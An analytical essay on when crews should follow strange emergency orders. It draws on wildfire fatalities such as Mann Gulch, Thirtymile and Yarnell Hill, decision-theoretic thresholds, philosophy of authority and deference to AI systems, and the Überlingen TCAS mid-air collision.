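Weick cites an estimate by Ted Putnam, an equipment specialist on the investigation team, that the group could have moved 15 to 20% faster without packs and tools. People who speed up by a fraction *g* on a climb that takes time *T* save *T* × *g* / (1 + *g*). The team estimated that the group walked for about five minutes and then ran for up to a minute. Over six minutes, the extra speed would have saved 47 to 60 seconds, more than the gap between Hipke and Blecha. Over the last minute alone, when Haugh and Erickson were shouting, it would have saved only 8 to 10 seconds. Dropping the packs and tools at the start could have saved most of the group, but by the end it would have helped few of them.

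The team's own analysis supports this. It concluded that the firefighters would have reached the top before the fire if they had recognised the threat from the start and either run all the way or dropped everything and climbed with the same effort. The team called the analysis incomplete because it was still waiting for autopsy reports and further interviews.

Weick offers several reasons why people hold on to tools. Smokejumpers learn to carry out everything a plane drops to them, and they practise moving with tools but not dropping them. Dropping a saw can feel like admitting failure. In a line of people, each sees that the person in front is still carrying a pack and concludes that things cannot be so bad. Quentin Rhoades, one of the eight smokejumpers who reached burned ground, climbed about 300 yards before he noticed that the saw was still on his shoulder. He then looked for a place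 to put it where it would not burn.

Rhoades was not defying anyone. The group that died may have thought the fire would miss them, which is the simplest and most convincing of Weick's suggestions. The fire had been running uphill across their path, and the brush was so tall that they caught only glimpses of it. If they did not know they had to outrun it, they had little reason to throw away their equipment.

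### Two other orders on the same hill

At 4:04 p.m., leaders told 23 people working along the ridgetop to go to a helicopter landing area that served as their safety zone. About five minutes later, flames blocked the way. Several leaders told everyone to turn round and led them down a canyon on the far side that nobody had planned to use as an escape route. Some were so tired they wanted to stop and open their shelters. The investigation team called the canyon a gamble, because a stray ember could have started a fire below the group. All 23 reached the road at the bottom, and fire filled the mouth of the canyon 30 to 40 minutes later.

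As they left, they shouted to Richard Tyler and Robert Browning, who had been directing the helicopter, to come with them. The two men shouted back that the others should follow them instead. Tyler and Browning ran along the ridge, came to a gully 50 feet deep and died in it. Their choice was reasonable given what they knew, since the canyon might have burned and the ground ahead looked flat.

The order to go down the canyon was strange, but people were right to follow it. They had an advantage over the crew at Mann Gulch because anyone at the front could see the flames that had made the first plan impossible.

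The most harmful order that day was an ordinary one. In the morning, the leaders decided to build the firebreak downhill towards the fire, which firefighters know to be dangerous. Several people objected. Erickson asked where the safe areas were and was told there were none. Rhoades decided not to go down. Then he saw others start digging and, since he had not worked on a fire for almost two years, concluded that he must have missed something. This was overreliance, and lack of time did not cause it, since the crew had hours in which to refuse.

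### Thirtymile: did they disobey?

On July 10, 2001, a canyon fire in Washington State trapped 14 firefighters on a dead-end road. Their leader, Ellreese Daniels, drove them away from the flames, rejected three rocky slopes as places to shelter and stopped where the road ran beside a river. According to NWCG's *Thirtymile Fire (Washington)*, the fire cut off their escape at 4:34 p.m. and reached them at 5:24. In between, some of them took photographs or wrote in their journals, and two civilians drove up and joined them.

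When the fire arrived, eight firefighters and the two civilians were on the road, and all ten survived. Six firefighters were on a slope of loose rock 96 feet from the road and about 25 feet above it. Four of them died. The other two left their shelters after a few minutes, went down and survived.

Daniels had tried to get everyone onto the road. The first version of the *Thirtymile Fire Investigation Report* (2001), released on September 26, stated that he had told the people on the rocks to come down "at least three times", and elsewhere that "these orders were disregarded". The head of the Forest Service then asked the investigators to look again at why people had stayed on the rocks. The corrected version of October 16 states that Daniels tried to bring them back, "but it is unknown whether they all heard the directive". In their account of the causes, the investigators also replaced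 a failure to follow directions to move with a failure to move.

To disobey an order, a person must hear it, recognise it as an order and decide against it. In the first report, the investigators treated evidence that Daniels called out as evidence of all three. The correction removes the finding of disobedience, but it does not show that the four who died were unaware of the order. The investigators also deleted a passage about a firefighter who left the rocks partly because Daniels had said to come down. If that passage was accurate, at least one person there heard him.

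The report was not corrected throughout. The US Forest Service's *Human Factors Analysis*, an appendix to the report, still describes a "low key conflict" between Daniels and two squad bosses about leaving the rocks, and still refers to the failure of some of the dead to respond to his direction. One squad boss, Thom Taylor, did discuss the matter with him. According to the US Forest Service's *Investigation Findings*, Taylor told Daniels that the rocks were a good place to shelter and that he would stay there. He later changed his mind, came down to recommend preparing the road, and went back up to watch the fire. He was still among the rocks when it arrived, and was one of the two who escaped. The position of someone's shelter is therefore poor evidence of what that person had decided about the order, since Taylor was among the rocks even though he had come to agree with Daniels.

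The people on the rocks had some reason to feel safe. Several crew members remembered from training that rockslides could be good places for shelters. Sixteen years earlier, firefighters at the Lake Mountain fire in Idaho had sheltered in a rockslide and lived, although the heat melted their canteens, according to the Salmon-Challis National Forest's *Butte Fire Staff Ride Preliminary Study*. But at Thirtymile, hot gas rose through gaps between the boulders, and dead wood burned among them. The training materials recommended rocky areas without explaining how hard it is to seal a shelter against large rocks. As at Mann Gulch, training may have led people away from the place their leader had chosen.

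Friendship may have mattered too. The Human Factors Analysis suggests that firefighters gathered with people they knew from their home district, regardless of squad, and all four of the dead came from the same district. People could have done all this without rejecting Daniels's authority. He had fifty minutes, far more than Dodge, and could have walked over and checked that each person understood. The investigators found no strong leadership at the site, and the crew did nothing to prepare the site.

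### Butte: obeying with everything ready

Of the four fires, the one that ended well was in Idaho's Salmon National Forest on August 29, 1985. Rothermel and his colleague Robert Mutch described it the following year in an article that Fire Management Today later reprinted as *Behavior of the Life Threatening Butte Fire*. Flames two or three times as high as the trees swept over 73 firefighters, who lay under their shelters for one to two hours. Five spent a night in hospital, but none was seriously injured. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and the clearings.

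Bulldozers had cut those clearings, each 300 to 400 feet across, about every quarter of a mile along the firebreak. Bill Williams, who was in charge of operations, had insisted on making them bigger. The Salmon-Challis study reports that workers on the line thought the clearings were already large enough, and one bulldozer operator called the idea "crazy". He was enlarging a clearing when the fire arrived, and he survived in a shelter. He said later that next time he would make the clearings twice as big. Following an order that looked wrong to him may have saved his life. The order was also easy to follow, because the worst likely result was some wasted work.

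One part of the afternoon resembled Dodge's escape fire. As the flames approached, Ron Yacomella, who was leading crews at the lower clearing, radioed a supervisor to ask whether he should light a fire. His crew then burned off about 200 feet of ground in front of the clearing before the main fire arrived. There is no record that anyone objected. But Yacomella's crew already had a refuge behind them, whereas Dodge was asking his men to walk into the fire he had lit.

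Investigators of the Butte fire credited good communication, supervisors who kept control and people looking after one another with preventing panic. That is plausible, since firefighters shouted encouragement from shelter to shelter. But nobody refused to enter the prepared clearings, so we can't compare those who obeyed with those who didn't. Without the clearings, even a disciplined crew would probably have died. Butte is therefore better evidence for preparing a refuge than for obeying orders in general.

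### Yarnell Hill: almost nobody left to ask

On June 30, 2013, the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a highly trained crew from Prescott, Arizona, were safe on ground that had already burned. Then 19 of them walked down through unburned brush towards a ranch they considered a safe refuge. The fire turned and cut them off. They had less than two minutes to prepare a place for their shelters, according to NWCG (2022), and nobody could have survived where they lay. They died about 600 yards from the ranch, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Granite Mountain crew followed all protocols in Yarnell Fire fight*. The twentieth member, posted elsewhere as a lookout, survived.

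Investigators established much about where the men were and what information had reached the fire's commanders. At 3:26 p.m. the weather service warned of winds of 40 to 50 miles an hour. At about 3:45 a commander asked whether the crew could spare people to help in the town of Yarnell. One of the crew's two leaders (it is not certain which) replied that they were committed to the burned ground. Wildfire Today found this exchange in a second inquiry, by the state's workplace safety agency, and did not recall it from the first. Outside reports that at 4:04 one of the men, Wade Parker, texted his mother a photograph, taken from a ridge, of smoke surging towards the town. According to *Lessons Learned From The Yarnell Hill Fire Investigation* (Morales, 2013), the crew left the ridge during a 33-minute gap in communication.

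Nobody knows who proposed the walk, whether he gave a reason or whether anyone argued, and these are the facts that would matter most for a study of obedience. The positions of the bodies are consistent with all 19 having agreed and made a mistake together, but also with some having objected and then obeyed an unsound order.

The investigators were cautious about the crew's motives. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) quotes their suggestions at length, and most are about what the crew "may have" thought. The men may have mistaken an early wind shift for the forecast one, or stayed off the radio because the channels were busy.

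Parrish and colleagues go further and argue that the fire and weather changed so often that the crew kept having to start over before they could make sense of the situation. They call this a "trigger trap". They also suggest that the crew treated the 3:26 warning as a false alarm and moved on, which would mean the men reconsidered too little rather than too often. The evidence doesn't show which account is right, so it can't support a lesson about how the crew reasoned.

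### What fatality reports leave out

The organisations that investigate deaths often have an interest in the verdict. The Arizona State Forestry Division commissioned the first inquiry into Yarnell Hill. The 54-person team's *Yarnell Hill Fire Serious Accident Investigation Report* (2013) found "no indication of negligence, reckless actions, or violations of policy or protocol". Phoenix New Times' *Yarnell Hill Fire Investigation Ignored Major Mistakes by the State* called this astonishing. A private company later gave the state a separate account, *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation* (O'Brien, Anderson and colleagues).

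Investigators sometimes find fault with people in their own agencies. Nine of the ten people on the South Canyon team worked for the two agencies whose firefighters had died, and the team still blamed a "can do" attitude among supervisors and crews. The Forest Service found that people at Thirtymile had broken or disregarded all ten of its standard fire orders. But an agency that employs both the leader and the dead must divide the blame between them, and the dead cannot give their side. The first Thirtymile report shows how easily evidence that a leader called to firefighters can turn into a finding that they disregarded him.

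Hindsight causes a different problem. Investigators know where the fire went, so they can tell which order was right. The South Canyon investigators calculated that the group could have outrun the fire if it had recognised the danger from the start, but this assumes knowledge the group did not have. The calculation is useful for judging how much an earlier warning would have helped, but it does not show that anyone was unreasonable to keep walking.

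Selection bias may be the most serious difficulty. Suppose crews refuse 200 strange orders over several years, and ten of the refusals end in deaths while the other 190 do no harm. If investigators write reports only on the deaths, a reader will see only the ten fatal refusals and may conclude that refusing is nearly always fatal, when in this example it is fatal one time in twenty. The same error can make obedience look deadly. Nobody can work out either rate from fatality reports without also counting the orders that crews followed or refused without harm.

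Fire reports occasionally record cases where obeying an order did no harm. *Forest Fire Shelters Save Lives*, published in Fire Management Notes, says that most of the more than 80 firefighters who opened their shelters at Lake Mountain were not in mortal danger. A supervisor who was there thought every shelter had been necessary, partly because some of the young crew members would otherwise have panicked. Although everyone survived and could be asked, people still disagreed about whether the precaution had been needed.

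Sound refusals are even harder to find. The Granite Mountain crew made one at about 3:45, when they turned down the request to send help to Yarnell and stayed on burned ground. If they had remained there, few people outside the fire would have heard of the refusal.

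## When is it rational to follow an order one cannot check?

Fatality reports cannot show how often strange orders are sound, so a crew given such an order has no reliable rate to go by and must act on an estimate. Elementary decision theory gives the level of confidence in the order at which following it becomes the better choice. That level can be far below 50%, and it depends as much on what the crew would otherwise do as on the order itself.

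### The threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the order is sound. Let *s*₁ be the chance of surviving if the crew follows it and it is sound, and *s*₀ the chance if the crew follows it and it is unsound. Finally, let *r* be the chance of surviving under the fallback. A crew that follows the order survives with probability

q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀.

Following is better when this is greater than *r*. Rearranging gives the rule:

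follow when q > (r − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

The top of the fraction is what the crew loses by following an unsound order instead of using the fallback. The bottom is the difference between following a sound order and an unsound one. The threshold is therefore high when the fallback is nearly as good as a sound order, and low when it is nearly as bad as an unsound one.

Nobody knows the right values for Mann Gulch, so the following ones are assumptions. Suppose a man had a 0.9 chance of living in the ashes if Dodge was right and a 0.05 chance if he was wrong. A man who thought that running gave him a 0.6 chance should have joined Dodge only if

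q > (0.6 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) ≈ 0.65.

Of the 15 men who ran, two escaped unhurt. If *r* is 2/15, or about 0.13, the threshold drops to about 0.10. A man should then have gone into the ashes even if he was 85% sure that Dodge was wrong.

Two smokejumpers with the same opinion of Dodge could therefore have rationally made different choices if they disagreed about their chances of reaching the ridge. If a man thought he could probably reach it, telling him "you can't outrun it" might have been more persuasive than any defence of the escape fire.

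The figure of 2 in 15 also combines two fallbacks, since four men headed for the ridge and the other 11 continued up the gulch.

| Estimate of the fallback | *r* | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| A hopeful guess about running | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| What happened to the four who made for the ridge | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| What happened to all 15 who ran | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| What happened to the 11 who kept on up the gulch | 0 | 0 (always follow) |

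These numbers are tiny, and the men on the slope did not have them. A survival rate calculated afterwards is not the same as the chance a man should have given himself at the time. But it matters a good deal which fallback a person has in mind, and "run" was too vague to have a single value.

The simple rule also treats *r* as the same whether or not the order is sound. At Mann Gulch it probably wasn't. Dodge lit his fire because he thought the crew could not get away, so if he was right about the ashes he was probably right about running too. Let *r*₁ be the chance under the fallback if the order is sound, and *r*₀ the chance if it is unsound. The threshold becomes

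(r₀ − s₀) / [(r₀ − s₀) + (s₁ − r₁)].

A man who thought running had a 0.6 chance of working if Dodge was wrong, but only 0.13 if Dodge was right, needed *q* above about 0.42, instead of 0.65, to justify following the order. An order that makes sense only in a desperate situation is some evidence that the situation is desperate, so a crew that compares the order with its earlier, more hopeful view of the fallback will require too much confidence before following it.

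### When strangeness counts against an order, and when it counts for it

Most of the men could not judge directly whether grass ashes would protect them, so they had to estimate *q* from what they knew of Dodge and from the fact that he had given such an odd order.

Suppose a source works properly in 95% of emergencies and is faulty in the other 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that its orders are always sound when it is working and always unsound when it is faulty. It gives an order as strange as this one in 2% of emergencies when working and in 20% when faulty. Over 1,000 emergencies, the crew would receive 19 strange orders from the working source (2% of 950) and 10 from the faulty one (20% of 50). So 19 of the 29 strange orders would be sound, and *q* is about 0.66.

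This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The crew starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the source is working. A faulty source is ten times as likely as a working one to give this order, so the odds fall to 1.9 to 1.

Although the source was right 19 times in 20, the probability *q* that one of its strange orders is sound is barely above the 0.65 that a man with high hopes of running would need to follow it. If he refused all 29 strange orders, he would lose 30 percentage points of survival on each of the 19 sound orders and gain 55 on each of the 10 unsound ones, so the losses and gains would almost cancel. If the faulty source gave such orders in 25% of emergencies instead of 20%, *q* would be 0.60 and he should refuse. Nobody on a hillside can estimate the rates that precisely. But if his fallback gave him only a 0.13 chance of survival,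 he should follow the order at either rate, so he wouldn't need a precise estimate.

The ratio between the two rates lowers *q*, so even a very rare order can count in the source's favour if a working source would give it more often than a faulty one in similar circumstances. The working source's rate is only 2% because most emergencies have ordinary solutions. Once those have visibly failed, a competent leader has to propose something unusual, while a confused one may well repeat the old plan. If the working source gives a strange order half the time in such cases, and the faulty one still does so 20% of the time, *q* rises to 0.98. The people on the ridgetop at South Canyon were in roughly this position when flames blocked the way to their safety zone and their leaders directed them down a canyon that was not part of the plan.

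A strange instruction can also count in favour of its source if the source's usual faults look different. If equipment tends to fail by freezing or repeating its last instruction, a detailed new instruction is some evidence that it has not failed in that way. The crew can use this argument only if they know how the source fails, and it does not help when the source may be trying to deceive them.

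### What surprising claims do to trust

People lower their trust in a source that surprises them, though the evidence for this is less firm than one might expect. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compared volunteers' behaviour with two mathematical models. In the simpler model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin, so any claim the listener thought less than 50% likely lowers their trust in the source.

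A listener's trust in a source can fall while his belief in its claim rises. Suppose he gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then hears it from a source he considers 95% likely to be reliable. In the coin-flipping model, his trust in the source drops to 79%, but his belief in the claim rises to 81%. An operator may therefore be right to find a source less credible after it gives a strange order, and should perhaps still follow the order.

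In one experiment, 131 people rated a person's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading one of the person's claims. Some read that a clinical nurse specialist had called Valium one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Unexpected claims like this lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, and expected claims raised them by about 0.45. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims again raised the ratings, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2 points, too little for the researchers to tell whether there was an effect.

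A third experiment, with 416 people, did not ask participants about reliability. Participants read a first claim and then rated a neutral second claim by the same person. Those who had read an unexpected first claim found the second about 0.64 points less convincing than those who had read an expected one. If this carries over to emergencies, a strange instruction may make a source's next instruction less convincing, even if that one is ordinary. It is far from certain that it does, because participants had nothing to lose and were rating statements about such things as a new heart medicine and a yacht race. Also, although some first claims were unexpected, participants did not learn that any were false.

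Collins and colleagues also found that people believed a claim less after hearing that an unreliable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, had endorsed it. This fits their second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a listener can treat a source as so bad that its claims are evidence for the opposite. Treating an instrument this way would seldom be wise in an emergency, because a faulty instrument is usually wrong in no particular direction. An operator who rejects its order should therefore return to the fallback rather than do the reverse.

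### Waiting, undoing and harm to other people

So far the crew has had only two options, but sometimes it can wait. If waiting would show for certain whether the order is sound, the crew could follow it when it was sound and use the fallback when it was not. Compared with following at once, this adds

(1 − q) × (r − s₀)

to the chance of survival, less whatever the delay costs. With *q* at 0.66 and the hopeful fallback of 0.6, the gain is about 0.19. The crew should wait if the delay takes less than 19 percentage points off its chances, and act at once if it takes more. At Mann Gulch waiting was worth nothing, because the answer would have come only with the main fire.

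If the crew can undo an action, it needs less confidence to begin it. Suppose that the crew can abandon an unsound order and return to its fallback at a cost of *c* in its chance of survival. Then *s*₀ is *r* − *c*, and the threshold becomes

c / (s₁ − r + c).

If *s*₁ is 0.9, *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.05, a crew that can go back should try the order when *q* exceeds 0.14. If the crew could not go back, *q* would have to exceed 0.65. Like the crew that can go back, the bulldozer operator at the Butte fire had little to lose by enlarging his clearing.

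Refusing an order may be just as hard to undo as following it, though people easily think of refusing as the cautious choice that keeps their options open. Rumsey's backup plan of cutting into the burned ground made running a better option, but only for a few seconds. Before choosing either option, an operator should ask how long the other will remain available.

The calculation changes again when the action affects people outside the crew. Let *B* be the harm that following a sound order would prevent, on balance and counting everyone, and *C* the harm that following an unsound one would add. The rule is then to follow when

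q > C / (B + C).

The rule about survival is the special case in which *B* is *s*₁ − *r* and *C* is *r* − *s*₀. If cutting off the area around Cleveland would prevent 20 times as much harm when needed as it would cause when unnecessary, the operator should obey the instruction to do so at any *q* above 1/21, or about 5%. An operator who followed this rule would sometimes black out a city while believing that the order was probably wrong.

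Many people would object to that, and not only because the figure of 20 is invented. Smokejumpers accept some danger when they take the job, but a patient on a ventilator at home has not agreed to any. Restoring the supply a few hours later does not undo that patient's death. Someone who thinks it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could multiply *C* by five, which raises the threshold to 20%. We cannot determine the right weight from the arithmetic, but it does show that an operator needs quite a heavy weighting to justify demanding near-certainty.

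### Should the crew weigh the order at all?

An experienced firefighter might object that crews do not calculate, and that the point of having a foreman is that they don't have to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of this idea. Under his "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, illustrates this with a lawmaker who decides which side of the road people should drive on. Drivers do better by obeying than by each working out which side would be best.

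*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out two further conditions. The authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people under it, and acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet in a fire. Dodge was trying to save the men's lives, and few of them would have chosen independence over survival.

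In Raz's account, a legitimate order replaces some of the reasons for and against an action rather than being weighed alongside them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that Raz compares such an order to a court's verdict. The judge has already heard both sides, so the parties do not reopen the case each time they have to comply. The argument for this rests on track records. If the foreman judges fires better than the crew does, a crew member who overrules him replaces a better judgement with a worse one, unless the crew member can tell when the foreman is wrong. Strangeness alone is a poor sign that he is wrong. In the example above, a crew that refused every strange order would reject 19 sound orders to avoid 10 unsound ones.

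Raz's test is less helpful about Dodge than it first appears, because its result depends on which class of directives the crew puts his order in. Dodge easily passed the test for ordinary orders on a fire, but he had no record with escape fires.

Raz also holds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through an inquiry proportionate to the importance of the matter. Kirby finds support in Raz's writings both for and against requiring that they actually believe it. Fifteen seconds is too short for such an inquiry, so in an emergency it has to happen beforehand. Placani objects that people often cannot tell whether obeying really makes them act better, and that the test at most gives them reason to act as if the authority were legitimate. That may be enough for a crew in danger, since at a threshold of 0.10 a man can sensibly walk into the ashes while believing that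 the foreman is mistaken.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a different objection. A financial expert's instructions might leave a client better off than his own choices would. She would then have authority over him by Raz's test, as Darwall reads it, but she plainly has no right to his obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall says the test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". Raz replied, on McBride's reading, that the expert is an authority only on what to believe. Once the client believes her, he knows what she knows about the investment, so he does not need her command.

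The reply fits the escape fire rather well. A man who believed Dodge about the ashes had his own reason to get into them, and they would have protected him whether or not anyone else came. An order about which side of the road to use is different because it works only if nearly everybody follows it. A crew given that kind of order has a reason to obey beyond its confidence in whoever gave it, since each person who goes a different way makes things worse for the rest.

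### From obeying to believing

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), basing her test on self-trust. A person has reason to adopt an authority's belief if they conscientiously judge that it is more likely to survive their own reflection than a belief they worked out for themselves. The authority's belief then replaces their other reasons on the matter, which philosophers call preemption. Their reason for adopting the belief does not depend on its content, since they would have had the same reason to adopt the opposite belief if the authority had held it. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense.

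Strange orders are a hard case for preemption, the requirement that an operator set aside his own opinion of an authority's order. If a living-room thermometer reads 400 degrees, the sensible conclusion is that it is broken, and the only evidence for this is the reading itself. A defender of preemption can answer that the odd reading bears on whether the thermometer is still an authority, and that one should set aside one's own opinion only after settling that. This seems right, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made preemption attractive, because the operator has to consider the order's content before deciding whether to set aside his own opinion of it.

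*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) disputes the demand that people replace all their earlier reasons with an authority's view. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (Lackey, 2016) argues against any general policy, whether of always replacing one's reasons or of always adding the authority's view to them. By contrast, *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* (Hexsel) defends a narrower version of the demand, in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

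The disagreement depends largely on whether the authority has already considered the person's reasons. A smokejumper's best reason against entering the ashes was that the ridge looked close. Dodge could see the ridge too and knew more about how fast grass burns. If he had allowed for the distance, a man who gave it further weight would have counted it twice. But a man who had noticed a gap in the rocks that Dodge could not see had a reason Dodge had not considered, and ignoring it would have made the decision worse. Lackey's refusal to prescribe a single policy is consistent with both cases.

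### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A crew still needs reasons to trust the source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject can choose between two experts who disagree. In an emergency, the two experts might be an AI system and the instructors who taught the operators to do something else. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use, some of which are easier to use than others when time is short.

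| Evidence | What limits it in an emergency |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Operators cannot judge most of the steps and have no time for a debate |
| Agreement from other experts | The others may have copied the first or relied on the same data |
| Ratings and credentials from other experts | They may not cover this kind of action |
| Interests and biases | Operators can learn of them only beforehand |
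| Past track record | It may contain few strange orders, or none |

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate without understanding the arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing more. The same caution applies to software that writes fluently on any subject.

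His treatment of agreement is the most useful part for a control room with several systems. Suppose that expert X endorses a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false:

P(Y agrees | X endorses, claim true) > P(Y agrees | X endorses, claim false).

A guru's follower fails this condition because he agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so a thousand such followers add no more evidence than one. Two programs that read the same faulty voltage sensor could fail it too. The strange order above has odds of 1.9 to 1 of being sound. If a second system agrees 90% of the time whether or not the first is right, its agreement leaves those odds unchanged. If it agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and only 30% when it is wrong, its agreement raises the odds to 5.7 to 1, and *q* goes from 0.66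 to 0.85. The operator therefore needs to find out how independent the second system is before the alarm.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An operator could reasonably trust a manufacturer's tests of its own system less for the same reason. But it would be a mistake to distrust the order itself for that reason without asking whether the manufacturer gains anything from it.

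Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. A novice can check them because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. In his example, hardly anyone in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will only need to look up. An expert who is repeatedly right must know something, especially when there were too many possible answers for luck to be likely. The same reasoning would support trusting an AI system whose specific and surprising proposals had repeatedly worked.

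Emergency orders are hard to score by their outcomes. If the crew follows an order to cut demand and the grid survives, nobody can simply look up whether it would have survived anyway. An engineer has to reconstruct the event to find out, so the novice must again trust experts. Simulated emergencies avoid part of this difficulty because the organisers can run the same case with and without the action, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

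### Can an AI system be an authority?

Goldman wrote about people, and philosophers now disagree about whether his work, or Zagzebski's, applies to AI systems. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", because what matters is that a source is in a much better position to get the answer right, and it need not have beliefs of its own. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) denies that a system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems can give testimony, which is usually defined as requiring an intention to communicate. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis, considers present-day AI systems unlikely to have such intentions.

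This dispute matters less to the decision to follow or refuse than it seems to. A thermometer has no expertise or intentions, but its reading still changes the probability that the room is hot. An AI system's proposal can likewise raise *q* above the threshold even if the system is only an instrument. The dispute matters more for blame. If an AI system resembles Darwall's financial expert, an operator who refuses its proposal may be deciding badly but is not disobeying anyone, unless the employer has ordered staff to follow the system.

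Lange rejects preemption even for systems that qualify. Users may assume that an opaque and usually accurate system has already considered everything they know, when it has not. They may also miss its mistakes, because it doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a person might. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with its verdict is left with none. These objections are stronger against systems that give only an answer than against those that explain it, though an explanation can also be wrong.

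Lange would have users treat the system's output as one reason among others. In practice his rule is to defer by default and to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

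This is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing all the evidence, which makes it easier to use under pressure. The fourth situation covers the smokejumper who has seen a gap in the rocks. The first is more troublesome, because an unfamiliar action in a rare emergency will often fall outside what people have tested. Lange expects few current systems to meet his requirements easily.

His rule is about belief, which a person can suspend. An operator with a minute left cannot suspend action in the same way, because not following the order means using the fallback. Suppose the operators learn that nobody has tested the system on this kind of emergency, and their confidence in its order falls from 0.95 to 0.5. With the survival figures assumed for Mann Gulch, they should refuse the order if the fallback gives them a 0.6 chance of survival, and follow it if the fallback gives them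 0.13.

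## What happens when a machine gives the order in a cockpit or control room?

Regulators require airline pilots to follow one kind of emergency order, so the pilots do not have to judge whether it is sound. If the collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit orders a climb, the pilots must climb at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. The rule was much less clear on July 1, 2002, when two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany and 71 people died.

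### How the equipment works

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the collision, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. From a series of replies, the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are approaching each other. In its simplest form, the calculation is

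time left = distance ÷ closing speed.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before a possible collision, so that the crew can look out and prepare. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an automatic order to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed to avoid the other aircraft. When the advisories came, the two aircraft over Germany were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, which left 35.6 seconds.

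TCAS instructions come without reasons. The pilots hear "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and a green band on a dial shows the vertical speed to fly. They should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and then reach 1,500 feet per minute. Starting from level flight, that moves the aircraft roughly 700 feet by the time the two planes would have met.

When both aircraft have the equipment, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Neither crew hears the other's order. A pilot who does the opposite of an order may steer into the path of a pilot who is obeying one.

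### Thirty-six seconds over Überlingen

A Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet on a clear, moonless night. A controller in Zurich was handling both planes alone because his colleague had gone to rest. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second screen. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alarm and the main telephone system. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a German controller who saw the danger tried three times to telephone him but could not get through.

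The Tupolev's commander was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was in charge. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. The table is based on the BFU's reconstruction.

| Seconds before the collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | The commander sees the Boeing, and his display shows it at the same height | The copilot has left his seat to go to the lavatory |
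| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The commander begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain responds in about two seconds |
| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
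| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic to the right; the Boeing is to the left | |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller is busy with the Airbus |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot mentions it again | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev crew discussed the conflicting orders for a few seconds. "It says 'climb'," the copilot said. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the controller repeated his instruction. The BFU thinks this ended the conversation and confirmed the pilots' decision. The copilot, the one pilot in the cockpit without an official role, was apparently the only person there who recognised the advisory's importance.

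The only sign of hesitation came six seconds after the order to climb, when the commander pulled back on the controls and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper. He may have been reacting to TCAS or to the copilot, but the BFU believes he was only steadying the descent.

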